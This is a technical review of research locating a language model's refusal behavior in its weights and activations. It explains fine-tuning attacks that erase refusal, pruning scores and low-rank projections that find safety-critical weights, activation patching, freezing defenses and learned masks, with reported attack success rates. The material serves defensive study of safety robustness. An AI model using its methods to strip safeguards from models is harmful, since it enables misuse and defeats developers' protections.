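# Locating Learned Safety Behavior in a Language Model's Weights and in Its Activations

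## What it means to locate safety behavior in weights or in activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token across a large body of text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Some part of the trained network must produce these refusals. Localization means identifying a small part of the model and showing that a behavior depends on it.

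Researchers look for learned safety behavior, such as refusal, in a model's weights and in its activations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every prompt once training ends. The activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer, so they differ for every prompt. Researchers look in both places because further training easily undoes refusal, and a developer who knew what refusal depended on might be able to protect it.

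### How models learn refusal and lose it

The simplest kind of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a written refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model gives those refusals a high probability. In other methods, people or models compare two responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A small amount of data can have a large effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 256 additional safety examples each. The original models gave unsafe answers to 6.2% and 7.3% of harmful test requests, and the retrained models gave none.

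That share is the attack success rate (ASR). For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests and a model with weights $\theta$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's response to request $x$, and the bracket counts 1 when the judge finds that response unsafe. Judges differ a good deal. Guo and colleagues used another language model, while Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, counted an attack as successful whenever the response lacked the usual phrases of refusal. An ASR of 40% in one paper may therefore not match 40% in another.

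Papers report ASR next to utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. Wei and colleagues measured utility as average accuracy on six standard tests of reading and reasoning. Reporting both matters because a badly damaged model can stop refusing simply because it has lost its general abilities. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that some damaged models score as harmful even though they may no longer be competent enough to help anyone do harm.

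In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning easily weakens learned refusal. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for under $0.20, and the model then complied with most harmful requests it had never seen. The same attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat took five weight updates. Fine-tuning both models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened refusal, but less. Guo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with harmless data on newer models.

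| Source | Model | Further training | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one pass | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | 6.2% | 75.4% |
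| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | 7.3% | 63.6% |

The studies in the table used different scoring and training settings, so their results don't show that newer models are more fragile. Qi and colleagues counted only responses that got the worst possible score from their judge, and they trained Llama-2 on Alpaca at the settings its developer recommends. Safety fell further when they raised the learning rate and shrank the batches. Guo and colleagues trained at that higher learning rate, with small batches. Their run also lowered Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the damage went well beyond refusal, though refusal declined far more.

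A perfect safety score before fine-tuning is also weak evidence that a model will stay safe afterward. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples started with an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 85.7%, higher than for the model without the extra safety examples.

### One layer, two explanations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling,

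$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part (Attn) moves information between token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after attention has added its output. The MLP part, a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Because each part only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can investigate which ones pushed the model toward refusing. Both parts read from and write to the stream by multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights.

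So take a toy model with one such multiplication, $y = Wh$. The first entry of $h$ records how harmful the request looks, and the second is 1 for any request. The first entry of $y$ is a score for refusing and the second a score for answering; the model does whichever scores higher. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A harmful request, $h = (1, 1)$, gives $y = (2, 1)$, and the model refuses. A harmless one, $h = (0, 1)$, gives $y = (0, 1)$, and the model answers.

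Now suppose that after fine-tuning the harmful request gives $y = (0.5, 1)$, so the model answers it. Perhaps the 2 in $W$ has shrunk to 0.5. Or perhaps $W$ is intact, and earlier layers now deliver $h = (0.25, 1)$ because they no longer register the harm as strongly. The output is identical. In general the change splits as

$$\Delta y = \Delta W\,h + W\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,\Delta h,$$

and someone who sees only $\Delta y$ cannot tell the terms apart.

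The two explanations call for different remedies. If the fault lies in $W$, a developer could freeze that entry before the next round of fine-tuning, constrain training so that updates avoid it, or retrain it afterwards. If the fault lies in $h$, freezing $W$ does not help, because $W$ never changed. The developer could instead monitor the first entry of $h$ on a fixed set of harmful prompts, penalize drift in it during training, or retrain the layers that produce it. Real models may partly resemble the second case. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had marked as critical for safety and found that this protected safety behavior only against minor fine-tuning.

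In a real network, weights and activations are also harder to separate, because earlier weights help produce $h$. If $h$ changes while the prompt stays the same, some earlier weight has changed. A developer can use activation findings to see where in the computation the loss of safety behavior appears, and weight findings to see which weights training altered. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the link between the two explicit by writing each layer as $Wh + b$, where $b$ is a constant vector. Adding a fixed vector to an activation is then the same as changing $b$, which shifts the layer's output equally for every prompt, whereas the shift from changing $W$ depends on $h$. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the equivalence between weight and activation changes is local and first-order, so it may fail when the changes are large.

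Two tools from matrix algebra come up throughout this research. The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. In the toy model, the weight change that broke refusal has a single non-zero entry, so it is the product of one column and one row. LoRA allows only changes built from a small number $r$ of such columns and rows. It keeps the original $W$ fixed and trains a product $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 32$, the setting Guo and colleagues used, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

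Limiting the weight update in this way gives some protection, but less as the training data grows. With LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples left the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on a narrower task, school mathematics problems, also substantially weakened refusal in the same model and in Gemma-2-2B.

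The other tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where each piece sends one input direction $v_i$ to one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Keeping the first $k$ pieces gives the closest approximation to $M$ that $k$ pieces can give. The toy $W$ has strengths 2 and 1, and its strongest piece happens to be the one that turns perceived harm into refusal. Real matrices come without such labels. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, applied SVD to the difference $W_A - W_0$ between a model's weights after and before alignment training, and took the strongest directions as a candidate safety subspace: a small set of directions that might carry safe behavior. Whether those directions carry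 safety in particular is a separate matter, and a large $\sigma_i$ does not settle it.

### Reading, removing and adding

Claims to have located refusal rest on evidence of very different strength. The weakest is correlation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the prompt is harmful. In the toy model, a probe would read the first entry of $h$ and always be correct, even after the 2 in $W$ had shrunk to 0.5 and the model had begun answering everything. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identified as a main limitation of the method that a probe may find information the model does not use. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) documents this problem in models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning on harmless data suppressed refusal, but the models still detected harm.

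Necessity is a stronger claim. A part is necessary for a behavior if the behavior disappears when the part does, and the test is ablation, which means removing or zeroing the part and watching what changes. With weights, a researcher sets chosen entries to zero. With activations, the researcher removes a direction $w$ from the vector,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

so that later layers can no longer read anything along it.

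Ablation can mislead whether a behavior survives or disappears. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a behavior may survive because the model carries the same information elsewhere, so an ablation without effect does not prove that the ablated part is unused. A behavior may also disappear because the ablation damaged a more basic ability. For example, a model that cannot parse a request will not recognize it as harmful, even though parsing is not a safety mechanism.

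A part is sufficient if it produces the behavior on its own. In the toy model, adding $(1, 0)$ to the activation of a harmless request gives $(1, 1)$, and the model refuses the request. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as the behavior occurring when only that part is active. Adding a vector to an otherwise working model is a looser test, because everything downstream still contributes.

Guo and colleagues ran both tests with one technique, activation patching, in which the researcher copies an activation from one model (the donor) into another (the base) as both process the same prompt. They used a safety-trained Llama model and the same model after 100 Alpaca examples. Their measure was the refusal margin, the average lead of refusing tokens over complying ones at the start of the answer. If the margin is $m_B$ in the base, $m_D$ in the donor and $m_\ell$ in the base after a patch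 at layer $\ell$, the effect of the patch is

$$E_\ell = \frac{m_\ell - m_B}{m_D - m_B},$$

which equals 1 when the patch carries over the whole difference between the models. Patching the final layer of the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse patch turned the safety-trained model's margin negative.

The 96.9% figure is close to guaranteed, because only a rescaling and the conversion into token scores come after the final layer, so copying that layer's state nearly copies the answer. The smaller effect of patches at earlier layers is more informative. The fine-tuned model still failed to refuse after receiving a healthy activation partway through. This points to its late layers, but the patch covered only one token position, and those layers could still use information from the others.

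### What a good localization has to satisfy

Researchers disagree about what kind of object a safety region is. Wei and colleagues mark individual weights (which they call neurons), while other groups mark whole rows or columns of a matrix, consecutive layers, or entries of a LoRA update. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) proposed three criteria that any safety region should meet.

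Reliability requires that intervening on the region changes safety behavior, whether by zeroing it, scaling it up or down, or freezing it during harmful fine-tuning. Tests of necessity and sufficiency fall under this criterion.

Locality requires that the same change leave the model's other abilities intact. This requirement is harder to meet, because refusing well takes general competence. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a user asks for five steps to commit fraud. The model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and write a suitable refusal. It uses most of these abilities for harmless requests too.

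Convergent identifiability requires that different safety datasets identify the same region. A region that changes with the harmful prompts may reflect those prompts more than the model. Li and colleagues observed that earlier work had largely checked the first two criteria and neglected this one. When they tested it, they found only low to moderate overlap between the regions identified with different datasets. They wrote the criteria for weights, but the criteria also apply fairly well to activations. A refusal direction should affect refusal, leave other abilities intact, and come out the same from different sets of prompts.

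### Custodians and adversaries

The usefulness of a localization also depends on who fine-tunes the model. Hossain and colleagues separate accidental from malicious tampering. In the accidental case, a custodian adapts a model in good faith and erodes its safeguards without noticing. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high school students whose makers trust the original safety training and never retest it. Because custodians want to keep the safeguards, they would be willing to freeze weights, mix refusals into the training data, watch an activation for drift, and discard a bad training run. Even knowing roughly where refusal is located could help them.

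An adversary who holds the weights can switch off freezing and monitoring, and can use a published map of the safety region to choose which weights to attack. Hossain and colleagues model this adversary as someone with full access who tries many training settings and keeps the most harmful result that preserves most of the model's general ability. Only protections the developer built into the weights before release can still help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as much easier to remove than safeguards on closed models. Developers rarely measure how much easier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

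Someone can have bad intent without being in the adversary's position. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, they uploaded their examples to OpenAI, which ran the training. OpenAI therefore still had a custodian's options against a hostile customer, such as inspecting the data, adding refusals, or testing the result.

Three questions remain open. Do searches in the weights and searches in the activations find the same thing? How well does each predict how much refusal a model will lose when someone fine-tunes it? And how should developers change training in light of the answers, whether the model is held by someone who wants to keep the safeguards or by an adversary who wants to remove them?

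## Finding safety-critical weights by pruning scores and low-rank decomposition

Pruning shrinks a neural network by setting some of its weights to zero. Engineers score each weight by how much it appears to matter to the network's performance, then delete the weights with the lowest scores. Wei and colleagues used such scores to look for the weights behind refusal in Llama-2 chat models. They scored the weights on two sets of examples, refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary instructions, and searched for weights that matter a lot for the refusals and little for the answers. Then they deleted those weights to see whether the model stopped refusing and kept its other abilities.

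The researchers collected Llama-2-7b-Chat's own refusals by prompting it with 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public dataset. The ordinary examples came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, with anything related to safety removed. Each round of scoring used 128 prompt-response pairs, which pruning researchers call calibration data.

### Scoring one weight at a time

Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the effect would take billions of runs. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) introduced a faster method, designed for pruning a network before training. It multiplies each weight by a variable that is 1 when the weight is kept and 0 when it is removed, then computes how fast the loss changes as that variable moves away from 1. By the chain rule, this rate equals the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. A single forward and backward pass gives the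 rate for every weight.

Wei and colleagues took the loss to be $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})$, which is low when the model finds the recorded response likely. Their SNIP score for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $W$ is

$$I_{\text{SNIP}}(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|,$$

averaged over the calibration data $D$. They take the absolute value before averaging. Otherwise a weight that makes one refusal more likely and another less likely could score zero even though it affects both.

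The score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. It extrapolates from the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, so it can be inaccurate if the slope changes between that value and zero. If the model already gives a refusal a probability close to 1, the loss is near its minimum and almost flat with respect to every weight, including weights whose removal would end the refusal, so the ranking depends on small differences between scores.

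The second score, Wanda, uses no gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, started from the observation that a few of the internal features in large models are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies a huge input can contribute more to the output than a large weight that multiplies a tiny one, so the size of the weight alone is a poor guide. Their score is

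$$I_{\text{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every recorded token. Deleting $W_{ij}$ on its own changes output $i$ by exactly $W_{ij}X_j$, and the score is the length of that change. When many weights go at once, the score becomes an approximation, because it ignores how their separate changes add up or cancel. Sun and colleagues ranked each weight only against others in its row, meaning those that feed the same output. Wei and colleagues kept that rule, and they recorded activations only while the model processed the response, leaving out the prompt.

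SNIP and Wanda are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. For a layer $y = Wh$ and a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $(\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial y_i)\,h_j$, so

$$\left|W_{ij}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\right|\cdot|W_{ij}\,h_j|.$$

The first factor is the same for every weight in row $i$, so on a single token the two scores rank the weights in that row in the same order. Over many tokens the rankings diverge, because SNIP gives more influence to the tokens where that output affects the loss. Wei and colleagues found SNIP slightly better in early experiments and used it for their main results on single weights.

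Sun and colleagues tested Wanda by deleting the weights it scored lowest. Deleting half the weights of LLaMA-2-70B lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks only from 67.08% to 67.03%. This is good evidence that low-scoring weights are dispensable, but it is much less informative about high-scoring weights, which a search for refusal has to rely on.

### Subtracting what the model needs anyway

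Deleting the weights that scored highest on the refusal data ended refusal in Llama-2-7b-Chat, but it also broke the model. Its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score about 38%, since three of the tests offer two options and the other three usually offer four. Any output without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, even gibberish.

Their remedy was to subtract. Let $S^s(q)$ be the weights in the top $q$ percent of their row on the safety data, and $S^u(p)$ those in the top $p$ percent on the utility data. The candidates for deletion are the set difference

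$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p),$$

the weights that rank high for refusals and do not rank high for ordinary answers. Here is a row with two weights, scored with Wanda.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | −0.5 |
| Input norm on safety data | 0.1 | 4 |
| Safety score | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Input norm on utility data | 3 | 0.5 |
| Utility score | 6 | 0.25 |

If each list contains the top half of the row, the first weight is on the utility list and the second is on the safety list. Subtracting the utility list from the safety list leaves only the second weight, although it is a quarter the size of the first.

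The cutoff applies to each row separately, so every row of every matrix contributes the same share of its weights to the safety list, whether or not that part of the network has anything to do with refusal. The subtraction removes more weights from some rows than from others, but the size of the final region still depends partly on the cutoffs, and Wei and colleagues searched over many combinations of them. Their figure of about 3% is better read as the share of weights whose deletion proved enough than as a count of the weights that take part in refusing.

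### From single weights to directions

A LoRA update changes a weight matrix along a few directions, each of which can affect every entry. If safety training also changed the weights along particular directions, scores for individual entries could miss it. Wei and colleagues therefore designed a second search, ActSVD, which ranks directions in a layer's output.

They record the activations $X$ that enter a layer while the model writes its responses, compute the outputs $WX$, and apply singular value decomposition to the result. If the columns of $U$ are the $r$ strongest output directions, then

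$$\widehat{W} = UU^{\top}W$$

is the matrix of rank $r$ or less whose outputs on those activations come closest to the original outputs. The proof is short. The first $r$ pieces of the SVD, which approximate $WX$ best, add up to $UU^{\top}(WX)$, and that is what the matrix $UU^{\top}W$ produces from the same activations. Each piece $u_iu_i^{\top}W$ is what the paper calls a "rank". An SVD of $W$ alone would instead order directions by how strongly the matrix could respond to some input. ActSVD puts a direction near the bottom if the recorded responses never excite it, however strong it is in $W$.

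Set difference has no direct equivalent for directions, since two directions can overlap partially. Wei and colleagues used orthogonal projection. Write $\Pi^s$ for the projection onto the strongest output directions on safety data and $\Pi^u$ for the same on utility data. They subtract from $W$ the matrix

$$\Delta W = (I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W.$$

Read from right to left, this expression takes the layer's output, keeps the part along the safety directions, and removes from that part anything along the utility directions.

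Suppose that $W$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, that ordinary answers produce outputs along $(1, 0)$, and that refusals produce outputs along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad W-\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

The refusal activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ now gives $(0.6, 0)$, which keeps the part that refusals share with ordinary answers and removes the rest. But the ordinary activation $(1, 0)$ now gives $(1, -0.48)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The method preserves the layer's output along the utility direction, yet the output for an ordinary prompt can still gain an unwanted component in another direction. This side effect disappears when the safety and utility directions are at right angles. How much it matters in a real model depends on how much safety and utility overlap, which Wei and colleagues measured.

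### Results on Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-2-13b-Chat on 100 AdvBench instructions held out from the scoring. They gave each model the plain requests, then the same requests with adversarial suffixes (strings optimized to elicit compliance). In a third test, they sampled five answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied.

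In the 7b model, deleting less than 3% of the weights, chosen by set difference, raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% on all three tests, while average accuracy stayed above 50%. The paper describes this as largely preserving utility, which is a little generous. Guessing would score about 38%, and the models with close to 3% of their weights deleted scored 51% to 53%, so they had lost between a quarter and a third of the original model's margin over chance.

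The result is clearer for ranks than for individual weights. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, or about 2.5%, was enough to undo most refusals. One model altered this way complied with 71% of the plain requests, 97% of those with suffixes and 91% in the repeated-sampling test, and its accuracy was still 58%. Without the projection step, removing only the strongest safety rank cut accuracy to 38%. The 2.5% of ranks can't be compared directly with the 3% of weights as a share of the model, because removing one rank can change all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

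Refusal also weakened before it failed on plain requests. With less than 1% of the weights removed, the 7b model still refused most plain requests but complied with nearly all of those with adversarial suffixes. Testing only plain requests would have missed most of the damage.

Deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores is a useful check, because it should do little harm if the scores are valid. In the 7b model, removing these weights left accuracy largely stable and made the model slightly harder to attack, whereas deleting just 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 50%. In the larger model, deleting the weights with the lowest SNIP scores gave a slight improvement, but deleting those with the lowest Wanda scores made the model easier to attack.

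The researchers also repeated the scoring with only the opening of each refusal, where the model indicates that it will decline. The set-difference results hardly changed. The method may therefore locate the weights that make the model start refusing, and much of what the model writes afterwards may follow from that opening.

To see where safety and utility share weights, Wei and colleagues compared the two top-5% lists in each layer with the Jaccard index, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, which is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. For directions they used a similarity score equal to the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces,

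$$\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the $i$-th best-matched pair of directions, one from each. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 when one contains the other. Both measures came out lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. Attention moves information between tokens for harmful and harmless prompts alike, so heavier sharing there is plausible. A deletion confined to MLP layers should accordingly do less collateral damage.

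### Why probing attention heads did worse

Wei and colleagues compared their scores with a standard activation method. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, which are units that work in parallel inside each attention layer. The researchers trained a linear probe on each head's output to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, then deleted between 10 and 300 of the heads with the most accurate probes. At any given level of the model's remaining accuracy, deleting these heads raised the attack success rate less than set difference did.

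About half of the attention-head probes were more than 95% accurate, and even the worst reached 78%. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model, so a high probe score does little to identify the heads that produce a refusal. Belinkov had described this weakness of correlational evidence.

The comparison isn't quite fair to probing, however, because it compares removing whole heads with removing single weights. Deleting a head removes all of its many weights, useful or not. Some later evidence suggests that the choice of unit is part of the problem. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used one search method with different units on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the method could remove only whole heads, it removed 8.9% of them and reached an attack success rate of 60%. With finer units, it reached a success rate of 96% and did less harm to general knowledge.

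### Freezing the weights that matter

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by overwriting these weights, freezing them should prevent the loss. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing increasing shares of the weights, starting with those with the highest safety scores. The table gives the attack success rate on plain requests after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
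|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped somewhat when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples, but it did almost nothing with a hundred, even when two thirds of the model was frozen. Deleting under 3% of the weights had been enough to end refusal, so refusal depended on at least some of them, yet freezing more than twenty times as many did not preserve it. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights. The other third of a model this size still has about two billion trainable weights, which leaves plenty of room for such routes. In the toy model $y = Wh$, fine-tuning can still change $h$ when $W$ is frozen.

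The experiment covers one model and one way of choosing weights. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much better protection with a different score, though they froze 90% of the weights.

### Newer scores

Qi, Wu and colleagues object to an assumption inside SNIP. Multiplying the gradient by the weight amounts to assuming that each weight will change in proportion to its own size, as it does when someone sets it to zero. Fine-tuning does not work that way. Their Expected Safety Impact (ESI) score replaces the weight's value with a standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$, as an estimate of how far the weight is likely to move:

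$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{S}(\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

They also replace the loss on recorded refusals with $\mathcal{S}(\theta)$, the average probability that a judge model assigns to the response being safe. Gradients can't pass through sampled words because sampling is discrete, so they replace each sampled word with a smooth mixture of possible words and backpropagate from the judge's score through that mixture to the weights.

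Qi, Wu and colleagues compared scores by adding random noise to the top 1% of weights under each score and measuring attack success on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many parallel MLP blocks.

| Weights that received noise | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 16.2% | 3.2% |
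| Random 1% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 3.5% |
| Top 1% by Wanda | 36.8% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| Top 1% by SNIP | 37.6% | 42.8% | 9.8% |
| Top 1% by ESI | 59.1% | 56.3% | 24.2% |

The random row matters most for judging the older scores. The same amount of noise in random places had almost no effect, so SNIP and Wanda clearly find weights that matter, on models that Wei and colleagues never tried. ESI does better, but the test may favor it, because SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight and this test added noise instead. The comparison also measures attack success but not utility, and none of the scores had utility subtracted, so some of the increase in attack success could come from damage to the model as a whole.

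In ordinary models, the weights that ESI ranks highest are mostly in the middle layers, in the attention matrices that determine what information each token passes on. In mixture-of-experts models, they are mostly in the MLP blocks of late layers. The result for ordinary models doesn't contradict the finding that safety is more distinct in MLP layers, because the two studies measured different things. A weight in attention can be very important for refusal and just as important for everything else.

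Another refinement keeps the sign that SNIP discards. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used set difference to find weights involved in writing harmful answers, a behavior they could observe by bypassing refusal. To first order, zeroing a weight changes the loss on a harmful answer by $-W_{ij}\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij}$. If the product of weight and gradient is negative, deleting the weight makes the answer less likely, so the weight was supporting it. If the product is positive, the weight was suppressing the answer. An unsigned score doesn't distinguish the two, so a deletion based on it can remove both kinds of weight, with opposing effects.

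Orgad and colleagues used the signed score to select about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Deleting only these parameters sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that bypass refusal. Deleting the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. The method could not remove factual knowledge without wider damage, so it does not isolate a small set of weights for every behavior it is applied to. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the same kind of two-dataset scoring to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

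Refusal and harmful writing relied on largely separate weights, and deleting either set left the other ability mostly intact. The refusal weights were concentrated in a short run of consecutive layers, while those for harmful writing were spread more widely. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the marked weights are necessary. When they kept those weights and zeroed all the others, the model collapsed.

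### Learning what to remove

All of these scores rate weights one at a time, but refusal may depend on combinations of weights. If two weights are redundant with each other, deleting either one alone changes little, so both score low even though refusal requires one of them. SafeSeek avoids this problem by searching for a whole set of weights at once.

Yu and colleagues give each unit $u$ of the model a trainable number $z_u$ and convert it into a switch,

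$$m_u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u}},\qquad \hat m_u = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_u > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

which multiplies the unit's output. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the switches. A hard switch has no useful slope, since its value stays flat and then jumps. In the backward pass Yu and colleagues therefore treat the derivative of $\hat m_u$ with respect to $m_u$ as 1, a trick known as the straight-through estimator.

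They train two sets of switches together. One set defines a large subnetwork $G$ that should keep the model's ordinary abilities but no longer refuse. The other defines a small subnetwork $C$ that should refuse harmful requests by itself. Besides the terms that reward those behaviors, the training objective includes

$$\sum_u \Big(\alpha\, m_u^{G} m_u^{C} + \beta\,(1-m_u^{G}) + \gamma\, m_u^{C}\Big),$$

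which penalizes overlap between the two, deletions from the large one and growth of the small one. For the safety experiments the units were attention heads and MLP neurons. A neuron here means one whole output of a layer with all the weights that feed it, not a single weight.

Yu and colleagues trained the switches on 100 examples. They then tested each subnetwork on similar requests and on AgentHarm, which is a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents and was not used in the search.

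| Model | Version | Attack success, similar requests | Attack success, AgentHarm | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Whole model | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Large subnetwork | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Small subnetwork | 0.0% | 0.0% | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | Whole model | 0.3% | 6.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Large subnetwork | 99.2% | 94.2% | 74.9% |
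| Qwen3-8B | Small subnetwork | 2.3% | 7.8% | not given |

In Llama, the large subnetwork lacks 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. The result is strong evidence, on a newer model, that the missing components are necessary for safety behavior, and the effect also appears on AgentHarm. General knowledge declines somewhat, as it did under set difference.

The evidence for sufficiency is weaker. The small Llama subnetwork keeps 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons and never complies, but these results cover only harmful requests. A subnetwork that refuses everything or produces unintelligible text would score just as well. Yu and colleagues saw a similar problem when removing a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off). Without the straight-through estimator, attack success fell to zero, but so did the model's score on school mathematics. The paper also uses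 "safety circuit" for both the small subnetwork and the part missing from the large one. Their different percentages show that the components the model needs in order to refuse are not the same set as those that can refuse on their own.

A deeper worry about any learned mask is that the units it removes may not be the ones that produced the original model's refusals. Gradient descent searches for a small deletion that makes the model comply, and its success proves only that such a deletion exists. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search over neurons alone, they reached 96.1% attack success by removing 0.32% of them and no complete heads. At least two quite different deletions therefore make the same model comply. SNIP and Wanda are cruder, but they rank weights by their role in existing responses, and compliance matters only in choosing the cutoffs.

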